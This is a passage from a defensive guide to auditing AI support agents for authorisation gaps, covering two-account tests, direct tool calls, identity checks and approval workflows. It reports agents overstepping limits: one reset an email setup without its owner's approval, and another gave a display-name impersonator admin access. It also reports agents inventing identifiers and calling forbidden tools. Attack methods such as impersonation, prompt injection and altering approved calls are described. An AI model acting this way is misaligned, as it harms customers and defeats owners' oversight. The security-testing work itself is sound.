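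Step 4 is the control, and agents often fail it. When *SudoBench* added a filter that blocked every unauthorised call, the models still handled only 63% of the pairs correctly, because they failed to complete many authorised requests.

The agent may also refuse at step 2 for the wrong reason, such as a tendency to refuse refunds in general. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026), a test of agents in company settings, uses 100 pairs of cases. In 98 of them, the instructions, the user's words and the list of tools are identical, and only the data behind the tools differs. The shop's team can use the same method by reassigning order 7002 from B to A and repeating the request word for word. If the agent now issues the refund, its earlier refusal depended on who owned the order.

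A third test customer with the same name as A is worth adding, because agents in an earlier experiment silently changed the wrong account when two customers shared a name.

### Judging the result

The agent's reply is poor evidence of what it did. The survey *Voice Agents* (2026) separates three events: the model produces a tool call, the software sends it, and something happens as a result. A transcript may show none of these events. Coval's *Evaluating tool calls* explains that a transcript doesn't show whether a call ran or which arguments it had.

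Comparing the database before and after the test is much better, but it misses anything that leaves the data unchanged. If the lookup tool returns B's order to the model and the model doesn't mention it, neither the database nor the chat will show what happened. The team should still count this as a failure, because the data has already passed the point where a check should have stopped it. To detect it, the team needs a log of what each tool returned. *DEPUTYBENCH* has the server record every tool call with its target and whether it was authorised, and a fixed program, rather than a language model, works out the result from those records and the final data.

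The comparison should also cover everything in both customers' records, not just the field the tester expects to change. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) checked its own scoring with scripted calls. One sequence recorded three $55 payments but produced only one receipt, and the automated checks accepted it because they had not been set up to count payments.

In another of these scripted cases, an agent tries a forbidden action and the server returns code 403, which means "access refused". *CRM-Agent-Bench* marks this as a failure because the agent tried. That makes sense for scoring a model, but it is a good result for an auditor looking for authorisation gaps. The service received the forbidden call and rejected it, which is much stronger evidence of a check than the agent declining in the chat.

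An agent can also reach the right final state by forbidden means. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) ran two small open models on simulated airline and shop tasks, then searched the logs for broken safety rules. In the basic setup, one model completed 21.2% of the shop tasks, judged by the final database, but broke a safety rule in every task it completed. Most often, it made up an identifier. When one simulated customer hesitated to give personal details, the agent looked up "John Doe" at postcode 12345, and the test environment accepted this as identification. Larger models may behave better, but testers of any agent should check the arguments of each tool call as well as the result.

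### Taking the model out

The test so far has gone through conversation, so the model may have prevented some failures that nothing else would have stopped. The team therefore repeats each forbidden request with the model removed. The tester keeps A's signed-in session and the rest of the software, but replaces the model's output with a fixed tool call:

`issue_refund(order=7002, amount=61.37, method="store_credit")`

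The tester should insert the call at the point where the runtime normally receives the model's output, so that it goes through every check a real call would. If the tester instead logs in to the payments service with the agent's service account, the call skips the runtime's check. A refund then shows only that the payments service has no check of its own. That is useful to know, but it doesn't prove a gap, because the runtime might have blocked the call.

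Some hosted platforms don't let customers insert a tool call. On these platforms, the team can make a test copy of the agent and instruct it to call any tool the tester names, with the arguments the tester gives. The copy keeps the same tools and session, but the model no longer chooses which calls to make.

Direct calls also let the team vary the proof of identity. *The Stochastic Deputy* (2026) describes such tests on a system that must keep several organisations' data separate. The researchers took a real user's identity, passed it through the live system's own code to a read-only copy of the database, and queried every table that held organisations' data. No query returned anything outside the user's rights. To check that the system wasn't simply returning nothing to everyone, they tried a different set of rights and got back only the matching rows. They also sent other requests, including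 ones with no login token, an expired token, or a genuine token edited to widen its rights. The server rejected them all. The shop's team can test its refund call in the same ways.

Each forbidden request now has two results. In this table, "refused" means that nothing changed and no private data came back, regardless of what the agent wrote.

| Through conversation | Tool call sent directly | What it means |
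|---|---|---|
| Refused | Refused | The check worked for this request. |
| Refused | Allowed | There is a gap, and the model is hiding it. |
| Allowed | Refused | The agent found another route, or the two tests differed. |
| Allowed | Allowed | There is a gap that anyone can use by asking. |

The second row, which matches the cancellations in fissible's mock shop, is the one result the team can't detect from conversation alone. They should report and repair it as a gap.

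The result in the third row is possible even though the model can only act through tools, because the agent may have used a different tool from the one the tester called. For example, the shop might have an `edit_order` function that can set an order's price to zero, which has the same effect as a refund. Alternatively, the direct call may have carried A's identity correctly while the chat server lost it. The tester should be able to tell which happened from the log of tool calls. The tester then sends the call that the agent actually made.

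Even when both tests end in a refusal, the team should check the log for a denied call. A tool that rejects B's order because the payments service is offline would produce the same result, which is another reason to run the control straight afterwards.

### How many times to ask

A check written in ordinary code normally gives the same answer every time, so a few direct calls per cell are enough. Requests made through conversation need many more runs.

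If an agent fails on a share *p* of attempts, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For an agent that fails 2% of the time, the chance that 20 attempts show no failure is 0.98²⁰, or 67%, so a team that stops after 20 attempts will probably miss the problem.

The same formula can be used in reverse to find how high the failure rate could be after a clean result. The usual method is to solve (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives the failure rate at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so *p* is roughly 3/*n*. This is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate.

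| Clean runs | Chance of missing a 2% failure rate | 95% upper limit (3/*n*) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67% | 15% |
| 50 | 36% | 6% |
| 150 | 5% | 2% |
| 300 | 0.2% | 1% |

(For 60 clean runs the rule gives 5%, slightly below the 6% from the Wilson interval used earlier, because it puts the whole allowance for error on the upper side.)

Failure rates this low occur in practice. Uppala (2026), in *Prompts Don't Protect*, gave three models written lists of the tools they were allowed to use, then put them in situations that encouraged them to use others. The best model called a forbidden tool 4% of the time and the worst 37%. If a particular request succeeded 4% of the time, a test of 20 runs would miss it 44% of the time.

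But Uppala's 4% is an average over many situations. It could mean that agents fail occasionally in every situation, or that they always fail in one situation out of 25. In the second case, a team could repeat a safe request 150 times and learn nothing about the dangerous one. It is also a mistake to pool runs of different requests. If the team makes 50 different requests three times each and sees no failures, the 2% limit applies to the average failure rate across all 50. Each request has had only three runs, so its own failure rate could be above 60%.

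The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. They aren't if the software reuses earlier answers, or if the runs share a conversation, since a model that has refused once in a conversation tends to refuse again. Runs on the same day can also share outside conditions. Suppose the agent always fails when the order database is slow, and the database is slow on 2% of days. A team that does all 150 runs on one day will miss the failure 98% of the time, rather than the 5% the formula gives. It is better to start a new conversation for each run, turn off stored answers and spread the runs over several days.

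The system and the test must also stay the same across runs. If the vendor updates the model after run 90 of 150, only the last 60 runs test the current agent, so its upper limit is 5%. If a run fails and the team rewrites the agent's instructions, the count goes back to zero.

None of this limits what an attacker can do, because the 2% failure rate covers only the team's own requests and wording, and attackers look for wording that works better. In Uppala's tests, models called forbidden tools in 48% to 68% of the tempting situations when they could see those tools, but in up to 96% when the user claimed special authority, as in "I'm the CFO". An attacker can also keep asking. At a 2% failure rate, a hundred attempts have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

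For an action that could hand over an account, no practical number of clean conversations is reassuring by itself. Testing the shop's 24 highest-weight cells with 150 conversations each would take 3,600 conversations, and even if none failed, the true failure rate could still be high enough for a patient attacker to exploit. The team should make the direct calls first and fix any problems they reveal. It can then use conversations with varied wording to look for routes that the direct calls didn't cover.

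### Chat, email and phone

The team should test each channel through the interface that customers use. Talk Python's *Red Teaming LLMs and GenAI with PyRIT*, an interview about Microsoft's testing software, says that testers may otherwise probe the wrong version of the model or miss faults in the code that connects the system's parts. If Meta is right, the Instagram flaw was a fault in that connecting code.

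In a web chat, the session can change during a conversation, so the tester should also sign out halfway through and keep asking questions. If A signs out and B signs in on the same browser, neither should be able to get anything from the other's conversation.

A emails the agent from A's own address about B's order. The team should read every message the agent sends, including copies to other people, because the reply to A may look harmless while a second message goes elsewhere. Email threads, like Slack threads, can have several participants, so in one test B should join a thread that A started and ask about B's own order.

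Phone calls take longest. At four minutes each, 150 calls take ten hours, so the team will rely more on direct calls sent along the path the phone system uses. Microsoft describes components in its testing software that turn written prompts into audio, so nobody has to read them out. The main danger is that the agent may mishear an order number, such as "7020" for "7002", and open a real customer's order. Test orders should have numbers that differ from every real one in several digits.

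*μ-Bench* (2026) tests voice agents in conversations that several users share. Its tools accept whichever requester the agent names, without verifying who is speaking. Across four agents, between 22% and 72% of the conversations with tools included at least one tool call that didn't match the speaker's intent or authority. Many of these conversations still ended with the right result, so a tester who checked only the final records would have missed those calls. When the researchers required a correct result with no unauthorised calls, the agents' scores on tasks with tools fell by 11 to 24 percentage points.

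The shop can test this with two people on one call. A passes the identity check, and then B asks for a change to B's own account.

### Staging and production

Many companies have a staging system, a private copy of their software for testing. It is the right place for most of the work, because the team can issue hundreds of refunds there and then restore the data. Microsoft's *Configure AI Red Teaming Agent in Foundry* describes running attacks in non-production or controlled environments so that customers aren't affected.

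A clean result in staging proves little if staging differs from the live system. Staging may have an older model, a service account with fewer rights, or a setting that supplies a test customer when the session is empty. Before testing, the team should compare the two systems' model versions, tool lists, credentials and permissions. After the staging test, it should repeat a small part in production, covering every highest-weight cell through each channel with a few conversations and one direct call.

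Production tests need tighter limits. The team uses only accounts A and B and never guesses an order number, because a correct guess would expose a real customer's order. It keeps refunds to a few pence, ships no goods, and uses its own delivery addresses and mailboxes. The people who monitor for fraud should know which two accounts the team is using and on what dates, or they may block the test and spend a day investigating it. But nobody should exempt the accounts from the normal checks, since the team is testing those checks.

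If a real customer's data appears anyway, the tester should stop, keep only enough evidence to show what happened, and report it as a security incident. The team shouldn't repeat the request to see whether it works again.

*The Stochastic Deputy* shows a middle way to test data access, which is to run the live code against a read-only copy of live data. This setup can't change anything, so it is safe for testing lookups but can't test a refund.

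### Permission to test a vendor's system

The shop can authorise tests of its own software but not of a vendor's. A hosted agent may share servers with other companies' agents, and if the separation between them is weak, a direct call could reach those companies' customers. The shop should read the vendor's published testing rules and its own contract, then ask for written permission. The permission should name the test accounts, dates, systems and kinds of request, and someone to phone if something goes wrong.

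A vendor that refuses to let the shop test its agent may still agree to run the requests itself and share the logs. The shop can also test its own services behind the vendor's agent, such as the payments service, without touching the vendor's system. The report marks any cell that nobody could test as untested.

Researchers sometimes test strangers' systems without such an agreement, and their precautions are useful even to a team that has one. Padilla contacted only MCP servers that were open to the public without a login, never tried to get past a password, and left out tests that could overload a server. On shared hosting platforms, the tests opened at most three connections at a time. Padilla reported the flaws to the people responsible and waited up to 90 days before publishing.

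One of these tests shows how hard it is to avoid touching other people's data. To confirm that outside text could alter a database query, Padilla sent a phrase that made the server return extra rows, and judged success from the size of the response without reading or keeping the rows. The server still sent out rows that Padilla had no permission to request. Marked test records avoid this problem because any leaked data belongs to the team. A company's own auditors also shouldn't treat a missing login as permission.

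### What testing tools can automate

A person can do the two-account test by hand, which may be the quickest way to test a small agent. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, observes that flaws exposing other people's objects are usually easy to exploit by hand but hard to find automatically. An automated tool has to work out which values identify an object, which earlier steps a request depends on, and who owns the object. Using two accounts with known orders provides most of this information.

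Promptfoo, a testing program for language-model applications, has plugins that write forbidden requests. The *BOLA (Broken Object Level Authorization) Plugin* covers requests for other people's records. In one of its examples, the sender claims to be a customer service representative who urgently needs a VIP's order history. The *Broken Function Level Authorization (BFLA) Plugin* covers functions the user shouldn't be able to invoke, and the *Role-Based Access Control (RBAC) Plugin* covers limits that depend on the user's role. Promptfoo bases the requests on the team's description of the system. The BFLA plugin also accepts specific identifiers, so the team can test requests about a particular order, such as order 7002.

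According to their documentation, all three plugins judge the agent's response, so they would pass an agent whose model refused every request even if its tools did not check authorisation. Promptfoo's *Tracing* describes a partial remedy. If the application reports its internal steps, Promptfoo can check which tools ran and with which arguments, and can pass this information to the program that grades the response. It can also give the steps to the attacking model, which then adjusts its next attempt. This is a tougher test than fixed wording, but it lets the attacker see things that a real customer couldn't. Tracing is off by default, and a step may be missing only because nobody programmed the application to report it.

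PyRIT, the Microsoft software mentioned above, sends large sets of prompts to a system, over several turns if necessary, and scores the answers. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) found that it does this well but can't observe actual tool calls. If an agent writes that it will disable a firewall, PyRIT can score the sentence but can't detect whether the firewall is still on. The Alliance's *Agentic AI Red Teaming* (2026) suggests recording the agent's tool calls separately and comparing them with the model's answers. The PyRIT evaluation also found that the software needs an expert to design the attacks, choose the models that write and score them, and interpret the results.

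Automatic scoring adds errors. The Talk Python interview warns of false confidence in a judge that is right 80% of the time. If that judge were equally accurate on good and bad answers, it would wrongly flag about 30 of 150 clean runs and miss one in five real failures. For most cells, comparing database records avoids these errors. A person still needs to review unclear disclosures, such as when an agent confirms that B has an account but reveals nothing else.

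RAMPART, which Microsoft built on PyRIT, fits the two-account test better. Microsoft's *Introducing RAMPART and Clarity* (2026) explains that engineers write each test as ordinary code that runs whenever the agent changes, and that the test can inspect tool calls and side effects. RAMPART can also repeat a test and apply a rule to the results, such as Microsoft's example that an action must be safe "in at least 80 percent of runs". A rule like that may suit the controls, where an agent that helps A nine times out of ten is tolerable, but it would pass an agent that sent a forbidden reset link and gave away B's account once in every five attempts. RAMPART's most developed tests are for prompt injection, so the team would have to write the two-account scenarios itself.

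Microsoft also offers a hosted service, the AI Red Teaming Agent. Microsoft (2025) lists leaks of sensitive data and prohibited actions among the risks the service tests for. Someone has to set up the scenarios and decide which results matter.

Corvus, which Padilla wrote for a survey of MCP servers, calls a server's tools with no model involved. Of its 34 modules, 13 read what the server declares about itself and 21 send live requests. Corvus gives each finding a confidence score from 0 to 100, reports findings that score 40 or more, and marks those that score 70 or more for human review. Padilla checked the high-scoring findings by hand before reporting 68 flaws, but hasn't yet measured how often each module is right or how many flaws it misses.

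Padilla designed the survey around an outsider with no login. Corvus can therefore find a refund tool that anyone on the internet can call, but this doesn't test whether one signed-in customer can refund another's order.

| Tool | What it automates | What a person still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Promptfoo | Writing forbidden requests, grading replies and, with tracing, checking tool calls | Supply B's identifiers, connect the tracing, compare the database |
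| PyRIT | Sending many prompts in several forms and scoring the replies | Design the attacks and find out which tool calls ran |
| RAMPART | Repeating tests after each change and checking side effects | Write the two-account scenarios and set the pass rule |
| AI Red Teaming Agent | Generating and running attacks from Microsoft's service | Set up the scenarios and interpret the results |
| Corvus | Calling MCP tools directly and scoring the findings | Confirm the findings and test with two signed-in customers |

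### Why a benchmark score is not an audit

This work is still needed when an agent's model has done well in a published security test. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) presents one such test, GrantBox, which examines how models use powerful tools when an attacker tries to misdirect them. It connects a model to ten real MCP servers with 122 tools, for jobs such as managing cloud servers, sending email and editing files.

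The researchers had a language model write 100 legitimate requests, which needed an average of 5.67 tools each, and 50 malicious ones. They planted the malicious requests in material that the agent would read while doing a legitimate task, and ran 500 attacks on each of four models in two modes. The attacks succeeded 90.55% of the time when the agent chose each step as it went along and 79.05% when it made a plan before starting, for an overall average of 84.80%.

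These figures are alarming, but they concern models without added defences, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge in leaving defences for later work. The score also doesn't show whether a particular shop has a gap, because the test didn't include that shop's checks, service accounts or customers. A shop using one of the four models might have no gap in its refund tool if it had a working ownership check, while a shop whose model resisted every attack could still have one if the tool would accept a forbidden call from any source.

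GrantBox also measures prompt injection, not whether the requester was entitled to the action. The agent works for one user whose credentials cover all the tools, so the attacker's call might well pass a check on that user's rights.

The same model can score differently depending on how the agent plans its work. Attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 94.6% of the time in the first mode and 74.6% in the second, while the rate for DeepSeek-v3 rose slightly, from 85.8% to 87.8%. If planning can change the result by 20 points, a company's own instructions and tools could change it too. The 500 attacks per model are also not fully independent, because the researchers drew them all from the same 50 malicious requests.

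GrantBox is more useful to an auditor for its engineering. It runs the tools in an isolated container, records the requests they send to outside services, and can rebuild the container after an attack. A team that sets up its staging system the same way can see every outgoing request and start each run from the same records.

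## Testing identity checks and human approvals

The two-account test assumes that the system has identified customer A correctly. Before serious actions, many agents add an identity check, such as a one-time code or security questions, or wait for a member of staff to approve the action. Per-call authorisation can't make up for a faulty identity check, as the ServiceNow flaw showed.

A verification code must go to a contact that was on file before the conversation began. Passing the check must permit only one action on one account. If the requester fails the check or the reviewer presses Reject, the action must not happen. The team can test these requirements with its two accounts by reading the records and outgoing messages, as before.

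### Where the code goes

NIST's account recovery rules describe two codes that look the same to the customer. A recovery code lets a locked-out customer back in and goes to an address the customer has already set up. A confirmation code goes to a new address and proves only that the person who enters it can read messages there. According to press accounts of the Instagram attack, the assistant accepted a confirmation code as if it were a recovery code.

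To test this, the team needs a mailbox, C, that belongs to neither account. The tester signs out, asks the agent to recover B's account and gives C as the address. Nothing should arrive at C. The tester then tries again in two steps, first asking the agent to add C to B's account and then, in a new conversation, asking for recovery. An agent that refuses the direct request may still grant the two-step one. As a control, a code sent to B's own mailbox should work.

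The agent must also check that the code was issued for the account and action in the request. The tester obtains a code for A's account and enters it while asking about B's, then uses a code issued for an order lookup to change A's email address. The agent should reject both attempts, as well as any code that has already been used. NIST requires codes to have at least six digits and a limit on wrong guesses. The tester should spread wrong guesses over several conversations and channels, because Ayoub and De Ceukelaire found an agent that didn't tie its limit firmly to the account.

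NIST also requires the company to send a notice to the customer's stored addresses after every account recovery, with instructions for anyone who didn't request the recovery. If the only other address on file is the one that received the code, the company must send a letter too. The team should check that B's original mailbox gets this notice, because the notice may be the real owner's only warning.

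### Security questions and voice checks

In Shi and colleagues' simulated bank, the agent is instructed to verify customers by asking for any two of their date of birth, email address, phone number and postal address. A customer's former partner could answer all four. The rule is also only an instruction to the model, which looks up the customer's record and compares the answers itself. This puts the correct answers in the model's input while it is talking to a possible impostor.

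*VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested phone agents that worked for a fictional bank under a similar rule. The agents were good at refusing to act for callers who failed the check, but they would tell those callers which detail was wrong. Suppose a stranger has narrowed each of two details to 100 possibilities. Guessing both together could take 10,000 attempts, but an agent that reveals which one is wrong cuts this to at most 200.

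An agent can also ignore a check that works. Baali and Raj (2026), in *Inquesto Score*, tested 13 configurations of a billing agent that could compare a caller's voice with the account holder's. They had tuned the comparison until it accepted the real customer and rejected every impostor in the test. Impostors still got the account changed or obtained its details 40 times in 117 calls. The voice check was correct each time, but the agent's tools evidently didn't depend on its result.

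### A billing agent with locked tools

*VAmoS Part Deux* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) moves the identity check out of the model's instructions and into the tools. The agent answers a utility company's billing line and has 16 tools for jobs such as explaining bills, taking payments and arranging instalments. A caller gives an account number, a full name and one further detail, which can be the last four digits of a payment card, a postal code or the amount of the last bill. A verification tool compares these with the records and returns to the model only whether they match and how many attempts remain.

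A team can test each part of this design on its own agent.

| Rule in the design | Test | The rule has failed if |
|---|---|---|
| Account tools refuse until verification succeeds | Before verifying, send a fixed tool call for A's bill | Any account data comes back |
| Three failures lock verification | Give wrong details three times, then the right ones | The fourth attempt succeeds |
| A failure doesn't reveal which detail was wrong | Get one detail wrong at a time and compare the results | The tool's answers differ, or the agent names a detail |
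| Later tools use the verified account, not one named by the model | Verify as A, then ask for B's bill and send a call naming B | B's data comes back or changes |
| Transfer to a person stays available | Ask for a person after the lockout | The agent refuses, or the person skips the identity check |

The model can still make up an answer when a caller asks which detail was wrong. The verification tool doesn't return that information to the model, so the made-up answer reveals nothing, but it may mislead a real customer.

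Meyer and colleagues ran 14 voice systems through 4,200 calls. In 99.0% of the calls they could grade, the agent used no account tool and disclosed nothing before verifying the caller. It made the right account changes in only 54.8%. An agent that never verifies anyone also passes the first test if it does nothing for callers, so the 99.0% is not the share of callers identified correctly. An auditor needs both figures for the same reason that every forbidden request needs a control.

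The design has weaknesses that these tests would miss. A discarded paper bill could be as useful to a stranger as the shop's parcel labels, because it normally shows the account number, name, postal code and amount due. Passing the identity check also opens every account tool for the rest of the call. The agent's instructions require the customer's consent before certain changes, but the lock doesn't enforce this. For an action as serious as changing an email address, the shop should require a new check that names the action.

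It also matters whether the system counts the three failures per call or per account. Each simulated call began with a fresh copy of the records, so the benchmark can't show whether a lockout lasts beyond one call. If the lockout ends with the call, a stranger who knows the name and account number can try three card endings per call. A thousand calls would cover 3,000 of the 10,000 possibilities, a 30% chance of success. But if the lockout applies to the account on every channel, a stranger can fail three times on purpose and shut the owner out. A sensible compromise is to lock the security questions for that account on every channel but still let the owner use a code sent to a contact on file.

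### Asking the wrong person

If its tools don't check identity, an agent has to judge it from the conversation. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on OpenClaw their own email accounts, access to the chat service Discord and control of a virtual computer. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make the agents misbehave.

One researcher changed their Discord display name to that of an agent's owner. In a channel where the researcher and the agent had already been talking, the agent noticed that the permanent user ID was different and refused to help. The researcher then opened a new private channel, where the agent accepted the name, deleted the files that held its memory and settings, and gave the researcher administrative access. The researcher's user ID had never changed, so software that compared it with the owner's before each action would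 have refused in both channels. Shapira and colleagues suggest adding the owner's ID to the agent's instructions, which would help, but the model would still make the comparison itself.

For the shop, testers should therefore repeat each impersonation attempt in a new conversation and on every channel. They should set A's display name to B's, and then to a staff member's.

In another case, the same agent that accepted the false display name reset its whole email setup without its owner's approval. A researcher who didn't own the agent wanted it to delete an email containing a secret. It had no tool for deleting emails, so it proposed the reset. It sensibly asked for confirmation twice, but it asked the researcher when it should have asked the owner, and then it went ahead. The owner had to reinstall the software, and the email was still on the provider's server.

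In a third case, a researcher posing as the owner of two agents emailed them to say that an impostor had taken over the owner's accounts. The agents checked by messaging the owner's Discord account. The story was false, so the answer they got was right, but a thief in control of the account would have given the same answer.

Shapira and colleagues were looking for examples of failure, so these cases don't show how often agents make such mistakes. They do suggest a way to test any confirmation step. Person A asks for a change to person B's account, and the tester checks where the agent sends the confirmation request. If A can answer it, the step doesn't protect B.

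### What happens after Reject

A company may instead ask its own staff to approve serious actions. *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (Deng, Lu and colleagues, November 2026) tested whether such decisions control what happens next. The study ran each case twice from the same starting records, once with Approve and once with Reject, and checked the resulting records instead of the agent's reply.

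Running both versions is essential. A simulated agent that never acted stopped all 100 rejected actions but completed none of the 100 approved ones, while one that always acted did the opposite. Deng and colleagues therefore measure the work still owed as well as the harm avoided. After a sequence of events *τ*, the work owed is

*P*(*τ*) = *A*(latest decision) \ done(*τ*),

meaning every action that the latest decision authorises, minus those that the records show are complete. The word "latest" matters because reviewers and customers change their minds.

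The researchers first tested three models on 100 retail cases each:

| Model | Approved work completed | Rejected action carried out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 96 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 97 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

No model carried out a rejected action in any of the 300 Reject runs, though the 95% interval for each model still includes failure rates of up to 3.7%. The models also respected all 72 rejections in a further test that added pressures such as an urgent delivery or an earlier, broader consent. Some of the seven unfinished approvals were reasonable, as when GPT-6.1-Sol disclosed a price difference and asked again. Others were plain mistakes, such as one in which a model confused the address on a customer's profile with the address on an order.

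The frameworks around the models did worse. CrewAI stopped all 672 rejected actions, but after a pause it failed to carry out 336 of 672 approved ones, because it never put the approved step back in its queue. When Google's Agent Development Kit received approvals for two cancellations in one reply, it carried out only one. Agno's error was more dangerous. In four runs, a customer withdrew approval for a bank transfer and authorised a different one, but Agno made the old transfer before it processed the new message.

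Deng and colleagues then examined public workflows for n8n, a tool for automating work by connecting steps in a diagram. From an archive of 5,606, they selected 100 with an approval path they could interpret. They ran the original steps after the approval but intercepted calls to outside services so no real messages went out. In 33 workflows, at least one of the paired runs didn't finish. Two more failed the Approve control, and six didn't allow a fair comparison.

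Of the remaining 59, 55 held back the action after the reviewer pressed Reject and four (6.8%, 95% interval 2.7% to 16.2%) carried it out. One of the four sent a reply to a customer, another queued a video for production and a third published a social media post. None of these three checked which button the reviewer had pressed. The fourth followed its rejection branch, but that branch set the record's status to "Approved". Changing the status to "Pending" fixed the error.

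All four workflows passed a check that an approval step was present. This check uses the diagram to confirm that the workflow can't reach the action without going through the approval. Each workflow did stop and ask a person, but in three of them any answer let it continue to the same action, and in the fourth the mistake was in what the rejection branch wrote. An auditor can find both faults by pressing Reject and looking at the records. The auditor should also leave a request unanswered until it expires, because some software may treat an expired request as approved.

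The 6.8% doesn't estimate how many companies have this fault, because the researchers chose workflows whose approvals they could follow, and nobody knows how many businesses run those workflows unchanged. Deng and colleagues say that their tests identify ways of failing but don't measure how common they are.

### Approving one action and executing another

Suppose a member of the shop's staff approves a £120 refund on A's order 7001, and the software then refunds order 7002. This can happen if the software stores the approval as a flag on the conversation and reads the order number again later. In *Approve What, Exactly?* (October 2026), Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill propose a remedy, arguing that an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent can't produce the approval, and "only if it commits to exactly the action that executes".

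A plain one-time code doesn't meet the second condition, because it could release any waiting call. European payment rules already require the code for a remote payment to be linked to the amount and payee that the customer sees, and a change to either cancels the code.

Kodathala and colleagues apply the same idea to every argument of a tool call. Their gateway runs on a separate machine that the agent can't control:

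1. The agent sends its tool call to the gateway. The gateway stores the call in a standard form and computes a digest, a short value that changes if any argument changes.
2. The gateway writes the approval card from the stored call and sends it to the user's phone. Any explanation from the agent appears in a separate box marked as untrusted.
3. The user approves, and the phone signs a message containing the digest.
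4. The gateway executes the stored call once. If the agent has meanwhile sent different arguments, the gateway refuses.

In simulated attacks, changing the call after approval worked every time when the approval covered only a session, and never worked against the gateway. The researchers could measure whether approvals were tied to specific actions in eight approval mechanisms from widely used agent frameworks. Three tied the approval to the action, one did so partly, and four let somebody change the action after it was approved.

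The card's wording matters as much as the binding. Fifteen language models acted as reviewers in a test. They refused 30% of harmful requests when they saw only the agent's own description, and 98% when they saw the gateway's card. In one case, the agent had added a hidden recipient to an email and left this out of its description. No human reviewers took part, so the test didn't measure how carefully a busy support worker would read the card.

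Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) propose a similar design in *Guarded Commits*, starting from how approvals are recorded. They point out that a log entry reading "Alice approved" records a past event but doesn't authorise anything, or identify what Alice saw or which version she approved. In their design, one small program holds the only credential for the action. Before acting, it checks the approval record against the item, the policy in force and the steps the workflow took. They tested the design only on reconstructed histories, not in a live company.

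Both designs fail if the agent has another way to act. The shop's team should therefore log in to a test copy of the payments service with the agent's own service account and try to issue a refund that nobody has approved. It should also:

- approve a refund on order 7001, then send the call with a different order number or amount;
- send the approved call twice;
- restore the conversation to a point just after the approval and resume it, since five of the mechanisms that Kodathala and colleagues tested then executed the action again;
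- withdraw the approval before the refund runs.

In each case, the records should show no refund that the reviewer hadn't approved, and no approved refund more than once.

A reviewer can still approve a call without knowing everything it will cause. *Agent Approval Laundering* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) studies this in coding agents, where an approved command to install software also ran a script that changed other files. If cancelling an order in the shop automatically triggers a refund, the card should show both.

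### Refusing the right person

Each of these checks can also turn away a real customer. In *VAmoS Part Deux*, 1,027 of the 4,200 calls (nearly a quarter) passed verification only because the tool accepted names that sounded like the one on file instead of requiring an exact match. The tool still rejected "Kamila" for "Camila" because it required the same first letter.

Some agents could be much stricter. Baali and Raj's configurations served impostors 40 times and refused verified customers only twice. Baali and Raj grade serving an impostor as critical and wrongly refusing a customer as a functional failure, which is less serious. That ranking makes sense for a single call, but wrongful refusals can add up because nearly all callers are genuine.

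Suppose 10,000 people a month ask the shop to change an account's email address, and 20 of them are impostors. A stricter check reduces successful impostors from ten to one, but also refuses 3% of genuine customers, or about 300 people. If those customers can prove their identity to a trained person the next day, saving nine accounts is probably worth the inconvenience. If they have no other way in, far more people lose their accounts to the check than to impostors.

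The agents that received the false story about a stolen account had no such alternative. They rejected the researcher's offers of a photograph and answers to personal questions. They were right not to let a stranger choose the proof, but an owner who really had lost the account could not have got it back. NIST's rules reduce this risk by requiring companies to let customers register at least two recovery addresses. The rules also allow recovery to take longer than an ordinary login, which gives the real owner time to respond to the notice.

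Approvals have a similar drawback. The 15 model reviewers wrongly refused 16% of harmless requests when they saw the full card, and none when they saw only the agent's description. Placeholder text in the test messages caused most of those refusals, and without them the rate would have been about 2%. People who are asked for approval too often may also stop reading the requests. When Zhang and colleagues added predicted side effects to the approval record, their policy required another approval in 17 of 18 cases. A looser rule required one in only seven, but missed two of the seven cases in which the command alone did not show an effect. The shop should therefore save human approval for large refunds and for actions that could hand over an account.

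The team should report wrongful refusals alongside the forbidden requests that succeeded. The tests should include customers with changed names, strong accents, old phone numbers or no access to their registered mailbox, and the team should follow each refused customer until they regain the account or run out of options. The human staff who handle refused customers need the same impostor tests as the agent, because an attacker who fails the agent's check will ask for a person too.

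## Searching the logs, repairing gaps and repeating the audit

When a test reveals an authorisation gap, the team needs to know whether anyone has already used it. Alerts rarely help, because a forbidden action looks like any other successful action. The team has to search the logs, and it will learn little if they don't record who requested each action.

### What each record needs

Suppose a per-call check refuses Dana's request to refund order 5302. A complete record would look like this:

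| Field | Entry for Dana's request |
|---|---|
| Requester | Customer 118 |
| Proof of identity | Password login on the website at 10:02 |
| Agent | Support agent, with the versions of its model and instructions |
| Tool and arguments | `issue_refund`, order 5302, £180, store credit |
| Rule applied | Only the buyer may have a refund (version 4 of the rule) |
| Decision | Refused at 10:06, because order 5302 belongs to customer 274 |
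| Effect | None; the payments service has no matching refund |

If a staff member approved the action, the record should also show who approved it, which arguments they saw and how many times the software has used the approval.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) checks logs against rules and allows three results: the action complied, it broke the rule, or the log doesn't contain enough to decide. If every relevant record lacks a field that the rule depends on, the result is always the third. This would be the result for a shop whose log names only the service account, however many refunds it records. Nobody can add the field afterwards, so the team should report that it can't tell whether there was misuse, rather than that it found none.

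The log should include refused attempts too. Suppose a customer asks for a £180 refund on their own order, is refused because the limit is £100, and then obtains two refunds of £90. A log of only successful actions would show two ordinary refunds.

### Why a transcript misleads

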